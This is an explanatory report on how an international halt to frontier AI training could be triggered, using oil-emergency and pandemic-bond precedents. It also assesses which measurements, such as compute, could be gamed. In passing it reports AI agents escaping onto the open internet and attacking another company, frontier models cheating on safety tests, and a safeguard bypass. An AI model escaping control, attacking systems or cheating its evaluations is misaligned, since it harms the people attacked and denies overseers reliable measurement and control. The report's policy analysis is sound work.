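# Automatic, delegated and discretionary triggers for an international AI halt

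## What a halt trigger is and the three ways to build one

A halt is a coordinated stop, across several states, to the training of the most capable AI models. Training is the process of turning data into a new model, which often takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Models already in use could keep running. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a halt more broadly, as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier (the most advanced) systems until researchers have good grounds to think the work can resume without catastrophe. Proponents worry chiefly that AI systems will escape human control, but they also fear the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and wars that grow out of a race between states.

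Governments could agree to begin an AI halt immediately, or they could sign a standby agreement, a treaty that sets out how they would halt later. Its main duties stay dormant until a stated event or decision activates them. A mutual-aid pact between neighbouring towns' fire brigades works in a similar way. It binds them from the day of signing, but they send help only when called. The trigger is the rule that defines which event activates the treaty's main duties, or who may decide to activate them.

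Drafters can choose the trigger separately from the duties. Two agreements could contain identical duties, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size and a right to inspect data centres, but work quite differently in a crisis because under one the duties start when a number crosses a line and under the other when governments vote. Much of the published work on halts deals with the duties and the preparations needed to carry them out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) outlines technical measures that would make a coordinated halt possible, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" for the full set of technical, legal and institutional preparations. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez argues that a switch is a misleading picture because the ability to stop something doesn't settle who may order the stop,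 what evidence justifies it, or whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

### The steps of activation

Activation runs through six steps, though some designs skip one or pass through several in an instant.

1. Observation: somebody, or some instrument, watches for signs of danger.
2. Finding: a secretariat or an official formally states that the conditions for activation hold.
3. Decision: a person, a body or a rule fixed in advance turns the finding into an activation.
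4. Possible override: governments may have a set period in which to block or cancel it.
5. Start of duties: developers stop their training runs and inspectors go to work.
6. Release: the duties loosen or end.

Perez recounts an episode from June 2026 that shows what happens when nobody has set out these steps in advance. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released a model called Fable 5, with a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for selected users. Somebody demonstrated a way round the safeguards (observation). Three days after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals (decision), but the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected to the grounds but complied. Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was fully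 restored on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass (release). One government stopping the use of finished models is a much smaller undertaking than several governments stopping the training of new ones. Even so, the parties disputed the evidence and who should have the final say on safety, although the technical ability to cut access was never in doubt.

Release gets the least attention of the six. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole arrangement. Their exit provisions mostly cover a single state that wants to leave early. The omission would matter for AI because companies with money at stake would try to meet any release condition regardless of its purpose, and others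 might try to prolong the halt after the danger had passed. A condition that closely tracks the real risk also tends to be hard to verify. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming, with a right for states to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

### Automatic, delegated and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger activates the duties when a measured indicator crosses a threshold that states set in advance, without a new political decision. A household fuse works this way, melting when too much current flows through it. The best-known case among states is the International Energy Agency's emergency oil-sharing system, which has a threshold of a 7 per cent loss of supply.

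With a delegated trigger, an appointed official or technical body activates the duties, usually on expert advice and under criteria that states have written. States do not vote on the activation itself. The Director-General of the World Health Organization holds a comparable power to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

A discretionary trigger is a political vote of governments. It works like a strike ballot, in which the members who will bear the losses from a stoppage vote on whether to start it. The UN Security Council votes in this way when it determines, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that a threat to the peace exists. "Discretionary" here refers to the vote, since a delegated trigger also requires judgement, as a lifeguard's job does.

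Real institutions mix these types. The oil threshold takes effect only after a secretariat finds that it has been met, and member governments can vote to stop what follows. A lifeguard may have orders to close the beach at a certain wave height. Among the proposals for AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would use a numerical threshold to determine which models come under oversight, and would have a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) decide whether development must pause. Identifying where the number, the official and the vote each come into the sequence is usually more informative than assigning a whole institution to one type.

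### Why states might fix a trigger in advance

A halt that everyone finds reasonable while it is hypothetical will cost money when it takes effect, and may mean losing a lead over a rival. Governments might therefore want to bind themselves in advance. The classic argument for this comes from economics, and it goes further than the worry that politicians will lose their nerve.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. Society is best off if nobody builds houses there. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, it makes sense to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers later put up the levees.

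Two periods are enough for the proof. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S a measure of how well society fares. By the time the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and a government looking for the best π₂ treats it as fixed. In doing so it leaves out the product

dx₁/dπ₂ × dS/dx₁,

that is, how far the expected policy changed what people did, multiplied by how much the change mattered in total. Unless one of those factors is zero, the policy that looks best on the day is worse than the plan the government would have liked to be held to. Kydland and Prescott stress that myopia is not the cause. A policymaker can weigh the entire future correctly and still end up here, since nothing makes later policymakers count the effect that their choices had on earlier expectations.

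AI developers could act like the house-builders. If they expect governments to back down when the trigger is met, they will build data centres and sign contracts as though training will never stop. Each of those investments makes a halt more expensive and governments more likely to back down. Developers who believed the halt would happen would have a reason to prepare for it, and perhaps to avoid triggering it. The commitment can also be conditional. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe the same action in all circumstances or different, pre-set responses to different ones, and a halt trigger is the second kind.

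The argument applies less well to treaties than to central banks. Kydland and Prescott assume a single government and an agreed measure of the social good, whereas states weighing a halt want different things and have no superior to enforce their commitments. They would also make rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations", but an emergency is exactly when an AI trigger has to hold. Their advice to keep rules simple is more useful for treaties, because anyone can then see when a policymaker departs from them. Finke assumes that great powers without the means to switch off one another's training would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and they would only have that reason to comply if a breach were easy to see.

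Writing the rule early usually takes more work at the outset. Lawyers distinguish a rule, whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts (a speed limit of 50), from a standard, whose content a court settles afterwards (driving with due care). Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create and standards more to interpret and apply, and that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily work out what it requires of them. A developer can check a planned run against a limit on training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP) much more easily than it can predict what an official will later consider an unacceptable risk.

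Nobody drafting a compute limit can foresee every case. The limit will catch some large, harmless models and miss a small, dangerous one. It will also become outdated as better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and some researchers would revise such thresholds every couple of months. Drafting a rule is also most worthwhile when it will apply thousands of times, as a speed limit does, whereas a halt might happen once or never.

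States do not have to settle the matter for all six steps at once. They could bind themselves early to rules on who decides, by what deadline and on what kind of evidence, while leaving open what the danger will look like. A delegated trigger is roughly this compromise.

### Two errors and three tests

The emergency button beside an escalator is one of the simplest stopping devices. Anyone may press it, and the hazard is usually obvious, but people can still fail to use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, outside Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026 and died ten days later. His shirt had tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders went past the marked button without pressing it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator.

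That was a miss, meaning a failure to activate when there was sufficient danger. A false alarm is activation without sufficient danger, and the unneeded stop can itself injure riders. Designers can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. Lowering the threshold or letting one official act alone makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, while requiring more proof or more votes does the opposite.

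How to strike that balance for AI depends on how much harm each error would do, and people disagree about that. A false alarm would make several countries give up months of work and its possible benefits, and they might ignore the next warning. A miss might leave no second chance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. People who share that view and think the chance is real will accept many false alarms, but those who think the danger is remote will not.

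Beyond how often it errs, a trigger faces three tests.

A trigger's speed is the time from the first observable sign to the start of duties, and every step adds to that time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the open internet and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack before its source was known, and according to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to work out that its agents were responsible. If a trigger had required a finding about the source, duties could not have started until those four days had passed.

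Manipulation means changing the measurement, the evidence or the decision-maker's incentives to cause or prevent activation. Volkswagen's managers and engineers changed the measurement when they programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. Perez points out that with AI, the tested system can now do the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had attempted to cheat. A competitor that is behind may also push for a halt that would freeze the leader.

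Legitimacy is the set of grounds on which those bound by a decision accept it: prior consent, fair procedure, competence and accountability. During the June dispute, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An international trigger depends much more on acceptance, because a sovereign state that rejects a decision can keep training, whereas a company has to obey its own government even while it disputes the decision.

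### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement to halt AI training is in force or on standby. Draft treaties exist, but Scher and colleagues, who wrote one of them, concede that the political will is missing. The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a binding AI agreement (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the summit's plans for further talks, due by November, and for a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help with observation, but it gives nobody the power to make decisions. UN talks on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons closed in November with an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Of the forty AI governance instruments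 that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate the stop or when operation may resume.

The nearest thing to a halt so far is one company's decision to delay training a model. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security around its weights (the files that constitute the model). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could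 not build AI safely.

So Anthropic made the observation, reached the finding and took the decision without an outside trigger. It also controls the release. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. StanislavKrym posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), and one commenter asked how outsiders could tell the delay from the ordinary gap between two training runs.

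## Activation by a measured threshold: the International Energy Agency and the pandemic bonds

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has its trigger because governments could not act together in the oil crisis of 1973–74. According to the agency's official history (1994), the industrial countries could respond jointly to the loss of oil only through a unanimous decision of the OECD, their economic organisation in Paris, so any opposition would have blocked a response. Sixteen governments founded the IEA in November 1974 under a treaty that they meant to work in the next crisis without a prior political decision.

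The treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, imposes some duties at all times and heavier ones only in an emergency. Members must always hold emergency oil reserves, at first equal to 60 days of net imports and since 1980 to 90 days, and keep a plan ready for cutting consumption. Under Article 12, only an emergency obliges them to cut consumption and to hand oil over to members that are shorter of it (allocation).

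### The thresholds

Articles 13 to 17 tie the emergency duties to four events.

| Event | What members must then do |
|---|---|
| The group loses oil equal to at least 7 per cent of its consumption (Article 13) | Each cuts consumption by 7 per cent, and members share oil |
| The group loses at least 12 per cent (Article 14) | Each cuts consumption by 10 per cent, and members share oil |
| The required drawing on reserves reaches half of what members must hold (Articles 15 and 20) | Members share oil and take the further measures that the Governing Board votes for |
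| One country loses so much oil that its consumption falls by more than 7 per cent (Article 17) | That country absorbs the first 7 per cent, and the others supply the rest |

The percentages refer to average daily consumption in a base period, which Article 18 defines as the most recent four quarters, with a quarter's delay for collecting the figures. The base period stays the same while emergency measures are in force, so the cuts cannot lower the baseline.

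Articles 13, 14 and 17 apply when the group or a country "sustains or can reasonably be expected to sustain" the loss. The agency can therefore act before storage tanks run low, since oil can spend weeks at sea and a blockade is visible long before the cargoes fail to arrive. But acting on an expected loss requires someone to forecast it, so the trigger doesn't rest on measurement alone.

A formula determines which members give up oil and which receive it. A member's supply right is the consumption it may keep after the compulsory cut, minus the oil it must draw from its own reserves. *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981), an audit by the US Congress's General Accounting Office, includes a worked example. Five countries normally use 10,000 units of oil a day between them and lose 9 per cent. The largest uses 6,000 units and produces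 more than half of that itself. After a 7 per cent cut (420 units) and a reserve draw of 83, its supply right is 5,497. It has 5,625 units available, so it must give up 128. Another country, which imports all 2,000 units it uses, has 1,700 left and a supply right of 1,793, so it receives 93.

The United States resembled the first country. GAO concluded that the United States would have to give up oil in most disruptions, unless it was the target of an embargo. Activation would therefore usually have required the most powerful member to send oil abroad during a shortage at home.

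### From a finding to activation

The agency's Secretariat, a staff of international civil servants, makes the finding that starts the process. It must consult oil companies and state the size of the actual or expected loss. Article 19 sets the timetable for the steps that follow.

1. Within 48 hours of the finding, the Management Committee, which consists of senior officials from each member government, meets to check the data.
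2. Within another 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board, where ministers or their delegates sit.
3. Within 48 hours of receiving the report, the Board meets to review the finding.
4. The Board then has 48 hours to block the measures, limit them or change their starting date. If it does none of these, the activation stands.
5. Members carry out the measures within 15 days.

Confirmation takes up to 8 days and implementation another 15, for a total of 23. GAO uses the same two figures, while the IEA's history of the agency puts the total at 24 days. Both totals are maximums, because the Board can set an earlier date.

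The fourth step is a reversed vote, in which the measures take effect unless enough members vote to stop them, and this is hard to do. In the treaty text as amended in February 2022, 30 countries (the agency now has 32 members) hold three general votes each, 90 in all, and divide another 100 votes according to how much oil they use. To block the group-wide measures, opponents need 68 general votes, which means 23 of the 30 countries, and also 60 per cent of all 190 votes. Any eight countries, however small, can therefore keep the measures in place by refusing to vote against them. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes and cannot block anything alone.

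Measures under the single-country threshold are even harder to block. Blocking them takes 81 general votes, or 27 countries, so a country in trouble needs only three others on its side. If the Board blocks a measure, an ordinary majority can reverse that decision at any time. The measures end through a similar process of findings and reversed votes, set out in Articles 23 and 24.

According to the IEA, the founders wanted the first decision to be technical and administrative. If governments had to decide whether the threshold had been reached, politics could influence the answer just when the system most needed to serve all members alike. As a political safeguard, the founders let the Board overrule the Secretariat, but only by a large majority. The Secretariat is still not fully independent, because the Board appoints the Executive Director, who, as GAO noted, serves at its discretion.

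The reversed vote protects a finding only once the Secretariat has made one. If the Secretariat makes no finding, Article 21 provides a different route. Any member may request a finding and, if none comes within 72 hours, take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the Board, which must meet within about another six days. The Board must then find by majority that the threshold has been reached, so the member has to collect votes in favour. After a Secretariat finding, it would have needed only enough allies to prevent a block.

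Two other provisions require governments to vote for action. When reserves fall to the level set in Article 20, the Board needs a special majority to decide what to do next, and if it deadlocks, it adopts no new measures. Under Article 22, the Board can at any time adopt any suitable emergency measure that the treaty doesn't list, but only unanimously.

### Sweden's request

The system's first real test began in December 1978, when the revolution in Iran almost stopped the country's oil exports. By March 1979 the Secretariat had assessed that the group as a whole was below the threshold but some members were above it. The Board responded with a political commitment to reduce demand by about 2 million barrels a day, roughly 5 per cent of the group's consumption. The commitment was not legally binding, and each government chose how to contribute.

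In May, Sweden, with a shortfall above 7 per cent, formally asked for activation of the single-country threshold. The Board found too little support among members and sent the case back to the Secretariat for more study and for talks with oil companies. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems and Swedish price controls. GAO reported more bluntly that the Secretariat had decided that no real emergency existed and that the situation would correct itself if Sweden took certain steps at home, such as raising its price ceilings. Several large oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased. When the IEA wrote its history fifteen years later, this was still the only formal request for activation it had received.

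The other members had a fair argument for refusing to make up Sweden's shortage, since Sweden could reduce it by letting its companies pay more. But Article 17 contains no test of what caused the loss or whether the country could have avoided it. Sweden had lost more than the stated amount, and the other members decided, with the case in front of them, that this was not enough to require them to help.

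Because the Secretariat had made no finding, Sweden needed a majority in favour of the measures. If the Secretariat had made one, opponents would have needed a very large majority to stop them. An AI agreement that copied the IEA's blocking rule would have to specify what happens if the body responsible for the finding does not make one.

A year later the agency added a test based on the cause of a shortfall. On 2 June 1980, at the Board's request, Executive Director Ulf Lantzke wrote to the heads of the national delegations explaining which cases the treaty was meant to cover. These were export cuts made for political or economic reasons, and interruptions of production or transport by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. Normal market fluctuations, ordinary operational difficulties in the industry and strikes did not qualify. Lantzke also excluded cases in which activation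 "would shortly become unnecessary" because the agency expected enough supply to return.

The Board later incorporated the letter into the agency's emergency manual, so the Secretariat has to follow it when making a finding. The IEA accepts that these judgements "reduce somewhat the automaticity" of the trigger. The exclusion for short disruptions probably gives the most room for argument, because nobody knows at the start of a crisis how long it will last, and a government that dislikes the measures can predict a quick recovery.

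### Measuring the loss

Even without the letter, working out whether a loss has reached 7 per cent takes judgement. The Secretariat compares normal supplies with disrupted supplies. It gets the normal figure fairly mechanically from monthly statistics, and is supposed to get the disrupted figure from two emergency questionnaires, one for oil companies and one for governments.

If those returns are not available, the Secretariat starts from the latest industry supply forecast. It then estimates how much oil the world has lost, using information from governments, diplomats and companies, and assumes that IEA countries' supply falls in proportion. The IEA describes these elements as "reliable but not mechanical".

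GAO was less confident about reliability. It cited an IEA analysis of monthly forecasts from March 1979 to April 1980, the period of the Iranian crisis. The forecasts consistently overestimated available supply, by 0.3 to 9.5 per cent and by an average of 4.2 per cent. An error of a few per cent matters more here than in most economic statistics because the trigger depends on a difference of 7 per cent.

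Suppose normal supply is 100 and the group really loses 9, which leaves 91. If the Secretariat overestimates what is left by 4.2 per cent, it sees 91 × 1.042, or 94.8. The loss then appears to be about 5.2 per cent, and there is no finding. In general, for a true loss *L* and an overestimate *e*, both written as fractions, the apparent loss is

1 − (1 − *L*)(1 + *e*).

With the average error, the real loss has to reach about 10.7 per cent before the measured loss reaches 7 per cent. With the largest error, it has to reach 15.1 per cent, well past the point at which Article 14 calls for the stricter measures. The Secretariat could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because it could not know in advance whether a given month's error would be 0.3 per cent or 9.5 per cent.

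These errors could arise without cheating. Tankers changed destination mid-voyage, and an export from one member could take weeks to show up as another's import. Some national systems left out importers outside the oil industry. Government staff were badly trained or changed often, and some cargoes were counted twice. The companies and governments that filled in the questionnaires could also have manipulated the figures, since they stood to gain or lose oil under the formula.

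In October 1979 the IEA reported that the errors in its data were "too large to allow meaningful reallocations in an emergency". It later told GAO's auditors that it could run the system with errors of 2 to 3 per cent. If the data overstated supply by 3 per cent, the real loss would have to reach 9.7 per cent before the measured loss reached 7 per cent. GAO's *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) found that the data were still unreliable and might delay activation in a crisis. The worst discrepancies were in the data for the countries that traded the most oil, including the United States.

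### Moving to measures without a threshold

Better data would not have made the trigger respond to the rise in oil prices, which caused much of the economic damage in 1979. The treaty's indicator was the volume of oil, and the group never lost 7 per cent of its supply, although world prices rose by 160 per cent, according to GAO.

The IEA has kept its volume threshold even though that threshold missed a serious crisis in 1979. It can point to 1990, when a price trigger would have produced a false alarm and the volume threshold did not. Spot prices doubled within two months of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait that August, but other producers made up the missing oil and there was no physical shortage.

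Members responded to the 1979 crisis by adding a second system. A 1981 decision requires the Board to meet promptly when a disruption of any size threatens serious economic damage. A 1984 decision created the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures, which rely mainly on releasing oil from reserves. The process starts when the Board's chairman judges that a "significant net loss of world oil supplies" has happened or is imminent. "Significant" has no numerical definition. Members then discuss how much oil each could release, for how long and by what method, and the Board decides on the overall response.

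Every member commits to contributing something, but not a particular amount. GAO reported in 1985 that governments had not committed in advance to specific actions in these smaller disruptions, because they believed the right action would depend on the circumstances. The IEA acknowledges that the 1984 measures require a political decision and give up what it calls the "fail-safe" feature of the sharing system. It considered this acceptable because the sharing system remained available for the worst cases.

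Members also had reasons to prefer the newer system of stock releases to the older sharing system. A release adds oil to the market at once from stocks that members have already paid for, and no member has to give oil to another. US officials told GAO that the sharing system was onerous and costly to run, and that members should use it only in a sudden and severe crisis. If an AI agreement offered governments a milder measure alongside the halt, they would have similar reasons to choose the milder measure first.

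The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 produced a third arrangement, which worked quickly. The invasion and the UN embargo had removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market. The Board met repeatedly through the autumn. It took no collective action because supplies were adequate, but it told members to complete their preparations. On 11 January 1991, four days before the UN's deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, it adopted a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available if fighting broke out. The plan listed each country's contribution. The United States would provide 1.125 million barrels a day from its stocks, and Luxembourg would save 2,000 by restraining demand.

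The Board let the Executive Director, Helga Steeg, decide when to activate the plan but required her to consult governments first. When the air campaign began on 17 January, she consulted them by telephone and activated the plan that day. Members had 15 days to deliver. The Board reviewed the plan on 28 January, kept it in force, and ended it on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

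Governments had therefore agreed on the plan's contents before the emergency, and an official chose when to activate it. The relevant event was the outbreak of war, which officials could observe directly without calculating it from questionnaires. Activation within a day depended on work that members had done in the more than five months between the invasion and the plan, when they settled their contributions and obtained the necessary authority at home.

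In February 1995 the Board changed how it would use the original trigger. It decided that the flexible measures should apply to disruptions of any size, so even if a loss reached 7 per cent, it would normally consider stock releases and other measures before oil sharing. It also asked the Secretariat to take full account of any stock release members were considering when reporting whether a loss had reached the threshold. Such a release can therefore reduce the expected shortfall and help keep it below the threshold. The Board did not change the legal text, and Article 19 still provides for activation unless a special majority objects.

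### The stock release of March 2026

The biggest oil disruption since the agency's founding came in 2026. War broke out between the United States and Iran on 28 February, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. In 2025 the strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 12 March, Gulf producers had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA* (2026). The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) put the loss above that of 1973.

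The agency's first public response was to wait. On 6 March, Executive Director Fatih Birol said that there was plenty of oil in the market, that the problem was a temporary, logistical disruption, and that there were no plans for collective action (Argus Media, *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet*, 2026). On 10 March he convened an extraordinary meeting of member governments, and the next day all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves (IEA, 2026). This was the agency's sixth and largest release, after those in 1991, 2005 and 2011 and two in 2022.

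It is not publicly known whether the Secretariat made an Article 19 finding. The announcement of 11 March describes a meeting and a unanimous decision, but neither it nor the IEA (2026) update on members' plans mentions a finding, the 7 per cent threshold or the treaty article behind the decision. The Secretariat may have made a finding that these two press statements omitted.

The size of the world's loss also does not show whether the treaty's 7 per cent threshold was met, because the threshold applies only to the group's losses. World supply in April was 95.1 million barrels a day, 12.8 million (about 12 per cent) below its February level, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026). If members had lost oil in proportion, as the IEA's 1994 manual assumes when better data are missing, the group would have been far past 7 per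 cent. In a later commentary, the IEA noted that a large global surplus had cushioned the early impact, and that China, which is not a member, had eased pressure on everyone else by cutting its crude imports by 40 per cent between February and May.

The measures look more like the flexible system than the sharing system. Members submitted their own plans for releasing stocks, and only some added other emergency measures. A full activation under Article 13 would have obliged every member to cut consumption by 7 per cent and to share oil. This evidence is not decisive, because Article 16 allows a country to use surplus reserves instead of cutting consumption.

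The unanimous vote was about as fast as the automatic procedure would have been. It came 11 days after the war began. If the Secretariat had reported a finding on the first day, activation would have been confirmed by 8 March under the treaty's timetable, and members would have had to act by 23 March. After the vote, members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, and those in the Americas and Europe from the end of March.

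Conditions favoured agreement, though, because the stocks already existed, the agency had organised five earlier releases, and every member would benefit from calmer markets. Governments considering a halt to AI training, by contrast, would each be giving up something they wanted to keep.

The crisis did not lead the agency to set a new threshold. When reporters asked later in March about another release, Birol said that no particular crude price would trigger one, as Daily Sabah's *World faces energy crisis worse than 1970s oil shocks* reported. He said the agency would look at conditions and discuss them with its members.

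### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a trigger that nobody could override. The Bank sold $320 million of them in 2017 to provide money for poor countries during epidemics, and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that passed the same risk to other investors. Bond buyers earned high interest in exchange for the risk of losing some or all of their capital if an outbreak met the conditions in the contract.

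Investors would not have accepted those terms if the World Bank, or a government that wanted the money, could decide when an outbreak was serious enough. The contract therefore had an outside modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, calculate the result from published case and death counts. No committee reviewed the result, and no vote could block it.

The conditions covered how many people had died, how far the disease had spread and how long the outbreak had lasted. For Ebola, the bonds would pay only after at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful of cases reached neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. The same World Bank facility sent money to the Congo from a separate cash fund that did not depend on the bonds' conditions.

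The rule about a second country made some sense for an instrument aimed at international epidemics, but it also excluded one of the deadliest Ebola outbreaks on record, with more than 2,000 deaths in one country. The IEA's members could decide that the threshold gave the wrong result in Sweden's case, but nobody had the power to make that judgment about the bonds.

COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but late. The contract required that 12 weeks pass from the start of a coronavirus outbreak and that cases still be increasing. The pandemic satisfied the last condition on 31 March 2020, three months after China reported the first cluster of cases and two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. AIR Worldwide confirmed the result in mid-April. The payout was about $196 million, of which roughly $133 million came from the bonds and the rest from the swaps.

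The waiting period protected investors from paying for outbreaks that would soon fade, but it also withheld money during the weeks when that money could have done the most to slow the spread. The World Bank had planned a second series of bonds but dropped the idea later in 2020.

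## Which measurements could start an AI halt, and how they could be gamed

An automatic trigger needs an indicator, and AI has none as direct as barrels of oil. Proponents of a halt fear a loss of human control that has not happened yet, so a treaty would have to rely on a quantity that rises with the danger. There are five main candidates.

| Indicator | Who has the figures | When a reading is available |
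|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, and inspectors if they can monitor its chips | Before the run, as an estimate from the plan |
| Scores on capability tests | Developers, AI safety institutes, independent testers | After training, and for most outsiders after release |
| Perplexity (how well a model predicts text) | The developer | During the first stage of training |
| AI's contribution to AI research | The developer, and a few outside testers | After training, and only once testers have a human baseline |
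| Serious incidents | The developer, the victim, sometimes the police | Days to months after the event |

Any of these measurements could stop tracking the danger once a halt depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s, while studying British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities start using it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone lying. If two ways of building a model work equally well and only one keeps the developer below the threshold, the developer will choose that one. How well a halt trigger works therefore depends much on how hard it is for a developer to change the number without changing the danger.

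### Training compute

Drafts of AI agreements often start with compute because it depends on physical equipment. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To find the chips, states would combine supply-chain records, power consumption data, inspections, whistleblower reports and intelligence gathering. These are standing limits, but a standby agreement could use the same measurement as a trigger, for example by starting the halt when any developer plans a run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors could estimate the size of a run before the model exists from the number of chips and days set aside for it.

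A fixed threshold loosens as developers learn to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose work Scher and colleagues cite, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If *h* is the halving time and *t* the number of months since states set the threshold *T*, a run at the threshold achieves what used to take

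*T* × 2^(*t*/*h*).

If the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 months, a run at the limit could achieve after one year what initially took 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and after two years what initially took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could match a model of that kind within the limit after 16 months. To keep the limit equally strict, states would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP within two years. An unchanged limit would become ten times looser in about 27 months at the central estimate of the halving time, 17 months at the fast end of the range and 47 months at the slow end.

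Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and efficiency has probably improved faster since then. The estimate also depends on the size of the training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real techniques behave like this, estimates from the largest runs overstate how quickly a low compute threshold comes to permit more capable models, and a treaty could not use the same correction factor for every threshold.

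On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models below 10²⁶ include some that advanced the frontier. California and New York laws both define a frontier model by a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, while the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the July attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵.

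In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish gave only an upper limit, and Anthropic has an interest in the debate, although it expects a lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of its competitors'.

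Many ways of staying below a compute threshold are ordinary engineering practices. A developer can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or spend compute on experiments and on generating training data, which a limit on single training runs doesn't count. It could also split one run into two and report them separately, and a state could hide chips. But the model being trained has little influence on this measurement, because inspectors would be counting operations rather than judging the model's behaviour.

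### Capability tests and company tripwires

Compute is only a proxy for capability, so drafters might prefer to test capability directly. AI companies already do this in their own safety policies, using what a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The primer, whose author helped develop the idea in 2023, calls X a tripwire capability. Its main example is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

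The commitment had a political advantage that would also help a treaty. People who expect the capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same text, because the second group expects to have to do little more than some testing.

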